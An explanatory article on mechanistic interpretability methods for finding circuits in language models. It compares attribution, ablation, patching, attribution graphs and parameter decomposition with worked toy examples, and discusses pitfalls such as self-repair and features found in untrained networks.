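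That head's contribution varied widely between runs. On the lower of the two measures, it was 88% in one run and only 32% in another, where the information must also have taken other routes. Four of the ten runs kept the same leading head from step 2,000 to the end, though the top three heads changed in every run. The smaller models thus tended to use the same kind of arrangement, in which some neurons detect number and a few late heads carry it to the verb, but how much each component contributed differed between runs.

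Nine of these ten runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added 45 training runs to the Pythia series, with nine new seeds for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues found that training generally went similarly across seeds, apart from a few outliers such as the two runs with loss spikes. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the data, so we can't tell from these runs which one caused a difference.

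Runs with similar training curves can still make different predictions. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel measured how much next-token probabilities differed between runs. The runs quickly became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. Predictions were more alike for common words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and content words such as nouns. A circuit for a frequent grammatical pattern, such as subject–verb agreement, may therefore recur across runs more reliably than one for a rare fact.

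## How can one find the pathways a trained model uses?

Yao and colleagues found the agreement circuit in Pythia by replacing the activity of heads and neurons and measuring how the choice of verb changed. Researchers can also read the weights, record which units are active together, or calculate gradients. These methods can give different results even for a network small enough to check by hand.

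Suppose a network's output is

*y* = 3*h*₁ − 3*h*₂ + *h*₃

The units *h*₁ and *h*₂ are always 1. The third unit, *h*₃, is 1 on input A and −1 on input B, and the two inputs are equally common. The output is therefore 1 on A and −1 on B. The table gives the absolute value of each unit's score on input A.

| Method | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Largest average product with another unit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
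| Gradient times activity | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times difference in activity between A and B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Change in output after zero ablation | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Change in output after mean ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in output after patching from B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Units *h*₁ and *h*₂ make the largest contributions, but these are the same on both inputs and cancel out. Only *h*₃ carries information about which input the network received. A method that compares a unit's activity with zero scores *h*₁ and *h*₂ highest, while one that compares it with the unit's average, or with its activity on the other input, scores *h*₃ highest.

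### Reading the weights

The simplest method is to look for large weights, which requires no data and no runs of the model. The product of the weights along a path is a better guide than any single weight.

Deep networks have too many paths to list. In each of the 36 layers of the largest Pythia model, a path can go through one of 40 heads or bypass them all. That gives 41³⁶, or about 10⁵⁸, paths through the heads alone, so researchers usually multiply the weights between two components at a time.

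In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced pathways in two language models built by Anthropic. They first trained a second network to reproduce the output of the MLP neurons using many features, few of which are active at once. The dot product of one feature's output weights and a later feature's input weights measures how strongly the first feature would directly activate the second.

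Many of the strongest connections made no sense. For example, the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games were often with features that had no clear relation to games. Millions of features share the residual stream, so their directions overlap, and two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. The connections were much clearer when the researchers kept only features active on simple sums. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for answers ending in 5.

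### Co-activation statistics

Co-activation statistics show which units are active together on ordinary inputs. The usual calculation averages the product of two units' activities over a large collection of text. The model has to process the text only once, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs.

In the example, the average product of *h*₁ and *h*₂ is 1. The average product of *h*₃ with either of them is 0, because the values on A and B cancel. The choice of pairs matters because the average product with the output *y* is 1 for *h*₃ and 0 for the other two units.

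Ameisen and colleagues combined co-activation with the weights. Their score for the connection from feature *i* to feature *j* is

*V*ᵢⱼ × (average of *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ) / (average of *a*ⱼ)

where *V*ᵢⱼ is the dot product of the weights and *a* is a feature's activity. The fraction is the average activity of feature *i*, with more weight on tokens where feature *j* is strongly active. If *V*ᵢⱼ is 5 but the features are never active together, the score is 0. If *V*ᵢⱼ is only 0.1 but feature *i* has an activity of 4 whenever feature *j* is active, the score is 0.4.

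Ranking the game feature's connections by this score removed many of the unrelated ones. But some connections with extremely small weights also scored high, so the ranking depends heavily on co-activation. The score also misses inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their connection scores 0 however important it is.

### Gradient attribution

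Gradient attribution estimates what would happen to the output if a unit's activity changed. If the activity is *h* on the input of interest and *h*′ on a comparison input, the score is

(*h* − *h*′) × ∂*y*/∂*h*

where ∂*y*/∂*h* is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the unit's activity. One forward pass on each input and one backward pass give the scores of all the units at once.

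In the example, the gradients are 3, −3 and 1. If the comparison activity is zero, the scores on A equal the weights. If the comparison activity is the activity on B, the scores are 0, 0 and 2, so the choice of comparison determines which units appear important. Both sets of scores are exact because the output is a linear function of the units.

Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to connections. It multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at the input of the component that receives it.

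In a non-linear network, the gradient at a single point can give a wrong estimate of how much the output differs between two inputs. Suppose *y* = ReLU(*h* − 1), where *h* is 3 on the input of interest and 0 on the comparison input. The output actually differs by 2. Multiplying the gradient by the difference in *h* gives an estimate of 3 using the gradient at *h* = 3, which is 1, and an estimate of 0 using the gradient at *h* = 0, which is 0.

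Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activities. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3, seven have a gradient of 1 and three have a gradient of 0, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. But this takes ten backward passes.

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. It holds certain non-linear quantities constant at their values on the input of interest, including the attention patterns and the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to control its size. Where the model multiplies two varying quantities, RelP halves the gradient. For example, if activities of 2 and 3 multiply to give 6, the gradient times the activity is 6 for each, which adds up to 12. Halving the gradient gives each a score of 3, so the scores add up to 6.

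*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, compared the two methods on subject–verb agreement in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. RelP did better in almost every setting and used a tenth as many backward passes.

### Ablation and patching

Intervening means changing a component's activity and measuring the result directly, which takes at least one run of the model for each component and input. Testing all 1,440 heads of the largest Pythia model on one input therefore takes at least 1,440 runs, whereas gradient attribution can estimate all the effects with one backward pass.

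On input A, the output is 1. Setting *h*₁ to zero changes it to −2, setting *h*₂ to zero changes it to 4, and setting *h*₃ to zero changes it only to 0. Setting both *h*₁ and *h*₂ to zero leaves it at 1, so testing units one at a time gives the wrong impression of what the pair does.

Mean ablation leaves *h*₁ and *h*₂ at 1, their average, and sets *h*₃ to 0, so the output is 0 on both inputs. Patching *h*₁ or *h*₂ from B changes nothing, but patching *h*₃ changes the output from 1 to −1.

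Zero ablation can give a unit an activity it never normally has, as it does for *h*₁. Mean ablation can do the same, as it does for *h*₃, which is never 0. A stricter approach, part of a test called causal scrubbing, replaces a unit's activity with values it takes on other inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found that this part of the test was much harder for their circuits to pass than mean ablation.

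Mean ablation and patching can also disagree. Suppose A and B are both pieces of computer code, and *h*₁ is 1 on code and 0 on other text. If half of all text is code, the average of *h*₁ is 0.5. Mean ablation then changes the output on A by 1.5, but patching from B still has no effect.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI encountered this problem when a model had to recall whether a variable in a Python program was a set or a string. The variable's name varied between pairs of programs but was the same within each pair, so patching between the two programs missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. Mean ablation, using averages over all the training text, produced more complete circuits.

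Path patching tests a single connection by changing what one component receives from another while the rest of the network receives the original activity. Yao and colleagues used a similar method to show that the agreement neurons came to send their information through a different head.

ACDC (Conmy and colleagues, 2023) is an algorithm that automates the search for a circuit. It starts with all the connections, tests them one at a time, and permanently removes any whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. The largest Pythia model has about a million pairs of heads in different layers, so testing every connection between heads would take about a million runs. *Attribution patching outperforms automated circuit discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes a much faster method, edge attribution patching.

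A search that tests connections one at a time can keep more than the network needs. With zero ablation and a threshold of 0.5, the search would keep all three units in the example, even though *h*₃ alone gives the same output. With patching, it would keep only *h*₃.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features activate one another on a single prompt, from the input tokens to the predicted next token. Ameisen and colleagues made such graphs for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model.

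The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's activity, a transcoder predicts what the MLP neurons will add to the residual stream. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

*m̂*ₗ = Σₖ *D*ₖₗ *a*ₖ, for all layers *k* up to and including *l*

Here *m̂*ₗ is the predicted MLP output at layer *l*, *a*ₖ lists the activities of the features that read layer *k*, and *D*ₖₗ contains their output weights for layer *l*. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for having many active features.

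The replacement model uses these predictions instead of the real MLP outputs. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded the easiest predictions by including only prompts on which the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%.

An agreement rate of 50% is too low for explaining individual predictions, so the researchers adjusted the replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and position, they added an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also fixed the attention patterns and normalisation at their values in the original model. These changes guarantee that the adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match doesn't show that the two models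 use the same mechanisms.

With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. It equals the source feature's activity times the total weight of the direct routes between them, including routes through attention heads. The target feature's input is the sum of these effects and those of the tokens and error terms. Because a graph can have millions of connections, an algorithm then removes the parts that influence the output least. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour.

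For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained several parallel pathways. One calculated the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimated the size of the sum with different precision. Later features combined the results to give 95.

The researchers tested this explanation by reversing the sign of selected features' activity in the original model. When they reversed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning would predict 92. The pathways were therefore largely separate, but the explanation didn't predict every answer.

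Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight on the most influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to an error term. One example graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

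Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs' predictions with the effects of ablating features in the original model. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of one feature on another was 0.72. In a separate test, the replacement model predicted the effects of a change accurately one layer later, but much less accurately many layers later.

### What an attribution graph can miss

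Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they leave out some of the most important steps. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because that word followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows that information from "Sally" reached the output, but not why the head attended to it. For one multiple-choice question, the graph also did not show how the model identified the right answer.

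Error terms can hide parts of a pathway. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph didn't reveal what led to the refusal.

A cross-layer feature can also skip steps that the model takes. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph made with separate transcoders for each layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version combined them into features at the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features appeared to strengthen each other across layers.

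Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to choose a later year. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that promote years after the prompt's year and suppress years before it. The researchers trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, which reached 59% token accuracy.

The researchers found features that are active just before large numbers, including one that also responds to dates in Roman numerals. Some of these features promoted the same large numbers regardless of the starting year, so one could promote 62 even when the prompt's year ended in 90. Another contributed only when the starting year ended in a number from 6 to 14. The transcoder may therefore divide a general comparison into parts that the original neurons don't have. The researchers also chose the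 features using a single prompt, so they may have missed others that matter for different years.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and its features only approximate the model. Arora and colleagues avoided both problems by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. They scored neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical number, then tested the highest-scoring neurons on 40 new pairs.

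They used two measures, both based on the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. Faithfulness is the share of this difference that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average activity. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit itself is set to its average. Both are relative to a baseline in which every unit is set to its average, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This completeness is different from the completeness score of an attribution graph.

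With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to come close to both ideal values. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had often treated the numbers in an MLP layer's output as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used each neuron's activity before the layer sums the neurons' contributions, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The researchers also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. They selected 23 of these neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those that an earlier study had found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model.

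Suppressing the Texas group of neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the strength of just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions tested. But intervening on the group for the general idea of a state never changed the top answer on the Dallas question, even though its neurons had high attribution scores.

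Ameisen and colleagues found neurons less useful than transcoder features, even after they ignored weakly active neurons. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison wasn't direct because it didn't apply the same gradient-based tracing to all the neurons. Neuron circuits have no error terms, but RelP also treats attention patterns as fixed, so its scores may not reflect why a head attends to a particular token. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

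### Dividing the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into parts, instead of starting with the activity they produce. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) require that the parts add up to the original weights, that the network need as few of them as possible on any input, and that each part be simple.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They approximated each weight matrix as a sum:

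*W* ≈ Σ_c *u*_c *v*_cᵀ

Each part takes the dot product of its input with *v*_c, multiplies *u*_c by the result, and adds the product to the output. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations on features that share directions.

A second network estimates how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training procedure then weakens the parts and checks whether the model's predictions change. It can reduce a part with importance 0 to any strength between 0 and 1, but must keep a part with importance 1 at full strength. It chooses some of the strengths at random and others to change the predictions as much as possible. It also penalises high importance values, which encourages it to find a small set of parts for each token.

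The method handles units that cancel each other, such as *h*₁ and *h*₂. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone doesn't. Because the method requires that any combination of unimportant parts can be removed without changing the output, it must count both units as important. A method that only removed all the unimportant parts at once could count both as unimportant.

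The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 had an importance above zero at each token. Many parts had a recognisable role. Some parts of the attention weights, including those for attending to the previous token, extended across several heads, so a computation need not belong to a single head.

The original model had a loss of 2.71, while a version with only the parts of nonzero importance had a loss of 2.94. The original had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training computation, so the selected parts leave out a considerable amount of what it learned later. The approximation also failed when the search for damaging combinations ran long enough. The average divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches is necessarily desirable.

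They also compared their method, parameter decomposition, with transcoders. Under each method's usual training objective, parameter decomposition needed fewer active parts for a given loss in performance. This advantage disappeared when the objectives matched, although the transcoders did worse than parameter decomposition when the test differed from their training.

### Training a model with few connections

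Gao and colleagues instead trained new models with simpler circuits. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also let at most one in four values be nonzero in most activations.

The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that had a loss of 0.15 with everything outside it set to its average activity. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

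One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a neuron or a single channel that carries numbers between parts of the model.

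Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. They confirmed this in the complete sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new error is stronger evidence for an explanation than reproducing known answers.

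With the number of parameters fixed, removing more connections made the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights made better predictions and had smaller circuits. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

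The circuits of a sparse model may also differ from those of an ordinary one. To connect the two kinds of model, the researchers trained them in pairs, with additional layers that translate activity from one to the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. This early result shows that the models represented similar information, but not that they used it in the same way.

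*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that many of the remaining weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models. In an ordinary model, the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so a single description of it is less useful.

### Which kind of dominance each method measures

The table shows which of the three meanings of a dominant pathway each method measures.

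| Method | Meaning of dominance |
|---|---|
| Weight size and products of weights | Largest weights |
| Co-activation statistics | Most often active, in combination with another unit |
| Weights multiplied by co-activation | A mixture of the first two meanings |
| Gradient attribution and attribution graphs | Estimated dependence |
| Zero ablation | Dependence on the whole contribution, including any constant part |
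| Mean ablation | Dependence on differences from the average |
| Activation and path patching | Dependence on differences between two inputs |
| Parameter decomposition | Dependence on parts of the weights, token by token |
| Pruning a weight-sparse model | Dependence for one task, in a model with few weights |

Measures of dependence can still give different results for a single input than for the average over many. In the earlier table of three pathways, pathway A would appear dominant in an attribution graph for one of the rare inputs that activate it, but would rank last when ablation effects are averaged over all inputs.

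## Is a strong or often active pathway one the model depends on?

A strong or often active pathway is not necessarily one the model depends on. Training strengthens pathways that lower the loss, but it can later shift their work to other parts of the model. For example, the first leading attention head for subject–verb agreement in Pythia 1B later lost nearly all its influence. A pathway can also be active on every example of a task because the model uses it for all text, so its activity is little evidence of a role specific to that task.

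Ablation seems the obvious way to find out what a model depends on. However, removing one component also changes what the later ones do.

### Backup components

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and run the later layers on the altered input. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes information from the input to later layers.

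Later layers compensated when an earlier layer was removed. In one example, removing the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, also lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was missing. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that directly added 2 to the logit would therefore lower it by only about 0.6.

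In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

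Part of this is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges whatever is left. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which a head supplies 0.5, and removing the head enlarges the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they consider this figure rough.

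Rushing and Nanda think most circuit searches can tolerate self-repair, because a search only has to determine whether a component matters, and a few components matter far more than the rest. Borderline components could still be misclassified. They also informally observed that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be subject to self-repair.

Backups are hard to find by removing one component at a time, because they may do little until the main component is gone. In GPT-2 Small, three heads do most of the name copying in indirect object identification, and earlier work had found eight backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways to identify these eight. Scoring each head by the effect of removing it alone from the intact model ranked a backup above a randomly chosen non-backup 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Scoring each head by how much its effect grew after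 the main three were removed did so 94% of the time.

The backup response can also build up gradually. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The backup response grew as they did so, while the heads that normally suppress copied tokens almost stopped suppressing them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a single deletion can't show whether a backup switches on or responds in proportion to the change in its input. Telling these two possibilities apart requires changes of several sizes.

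Layers also counteract one another when no component has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, this pattern was not consistently present 5% of the way through training, but it had begun to appear by 21%. A pathway can therefore add a large vector to the stream and the next layer may remove part of it.

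### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani, whose OLMo 2 results came up earlier, ran their main experiments on five fully trained models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions.

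For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half the examples. They then set the circuit's activity to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They ran this procedure twice, once with heads and whole MLP layers as the units and once with single MLP neurons.

The table gives three results for each kind of unit and attribution method. Reuse is the share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit. Necessity, as in the OLMo 2 results, is the extra accuracy lost compared with removing random units. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is.

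| Units and attribution method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers varied little across examples, but removing another task's circuit hurt a task nearly as much as removing its own. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits found with integrated gradients shared 14 whole MLP layers and three heads, one of which was an attention sink. Removing a neuron circuit mainly hurt its own task, but few neurons recurred across examples.

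Li and Subramani also removed only the heads and MLP layers that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For five of the six tasks, this reduced accuracy on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. Addition was the exception, as removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Features can be selected often without being necessary for the task, as a test with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B shows. For indirect object identification, 256 features were among the top 10% in at least half of the prompts, but removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top 10% instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, reducing its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template,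 while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

Replacing activity with its average instead of zero did not change the main conclusions. But the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks required several steps. A larger model might have room for circuits that are both stable and specific.

### More than one correct circuit

The two attribution methods often found different circuits for the same task. For attention heads and MLP layers, the average overlap (shared units divided by all units in either circuit) was 0.23. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

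Some of this disagreement comes from the methods, but several different circuits can also explain the same behaviour, as Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025. A made-up network with four hidden units is enough to show the problem. It has to decide whether two inputs, *p* and *q*, each 0 or 1, are different:

*u*₁ = ReLU(*p* − *q*), *u*₂ = ReLU(*q* − *p*), *u*₃ = ReLU(*p* + *q*), *u*₄ = ReLU(*p* + *q* − 1)

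score = ½(*u*₁ + *u*₂) + ½(*u*₃ − 2*u*₄)

The answer is "different" if the score is above 0.25.

| *p*, *q* | Full network | Only *u*₁ and *u*₂ | Only *u*₃ and *u*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each pair gives the right answer on every input when the other pair is set to zero, but stops working if it loses a unit. The two pairs use different methods. The first checks whether one input is larger than the other, while the second adds the inputs and subtracts 2 if both are 1.

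The usual reply is that stricter causal tests narrow the choice. Neither pair is necessary, because the network still answers correctly when either pair is removed on its own. Another test is to change a unit inside the full network and see which explanation predicts the result. On the input 1, 0, setting *u*₃ to 0 lowers the score to 0.5, so the answer is still "different", whereas the second pair alone would predict a score of 0 and the answer "same". Setting *u*₄ to 1 instead changes the answer to "same", but the first pair alone would predict no change. Only the circuit with all four units predicts both results. Such tests can't distinguish between explanations that make the same prediction for every change tried.

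### Interpretable features in untrained networks

A feature can also look meaningful in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on untrained versions of the same models. Some untrained versions had their original starting weights, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.

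A language model described 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, based on the texts that activated each feature most. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. Its scores were similar for trained and random weights in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but lower for random weights in the smallest model. Measures of how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the activations also often did not distinguish trained from random weights.

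The scores dropped to near chance in a control that gave a word a new random vector each time it occurred. This suggests that an autoencoder can find features for individual words in a network with random weights because each word still starts from the same vector whenever it appears. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one feature was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". Such features are easy to describe even though training did not produce them.

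A better measure was how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is token *i*'s share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. In trained models the entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if features become more abstract. With random weights it tended to stay low.

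High entropy alone isn't enough, because the control had it too and its features made no sense. The trained model differed in having some features with both high entropy and an accurate description. Heap and colleagues tested only Pythia models, and they don't claim that autoencoders find no learned features in trained models. But a clear description doesn't show that training produced a feature, let alone that the model depends on it.

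### Checks for a claim about a dominant pathway

Before concluding that a model depends on a pathway for a task, researchers should make these checks:

| Check | What to do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the pathway, alone and together with likely backups | The model can do the task without it |
| Sufficiency | Keep the pathway and set everything else to its average activity | The task also needs other pathways |
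| Random components | Remove the same number of random components of the same types | Any loss of that size does similar damage |
| Other tasks | Remove the pathway and test unrelated tasks | The pathway has a general role |
| Untrained model | Repeat the analysis with random weights | The result comes from the data or the architecture |
| Unseen examples | Test examples that played no part in finding the pathway | The explanation fits only the original examples |

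To limit the side effects of ablation, Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation. When comparing against an untrained model, it's better to match the size of the trained weights than to use only the original starting weights. Heap and colleagues found that matched networks resembled the trained ones more closely, which makes them a harder baseline to beat.

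The unseen examples should also differ in form from the original ones, because an adverb before the verb was enough to weaken the agreement circuit in Pythia 1B.
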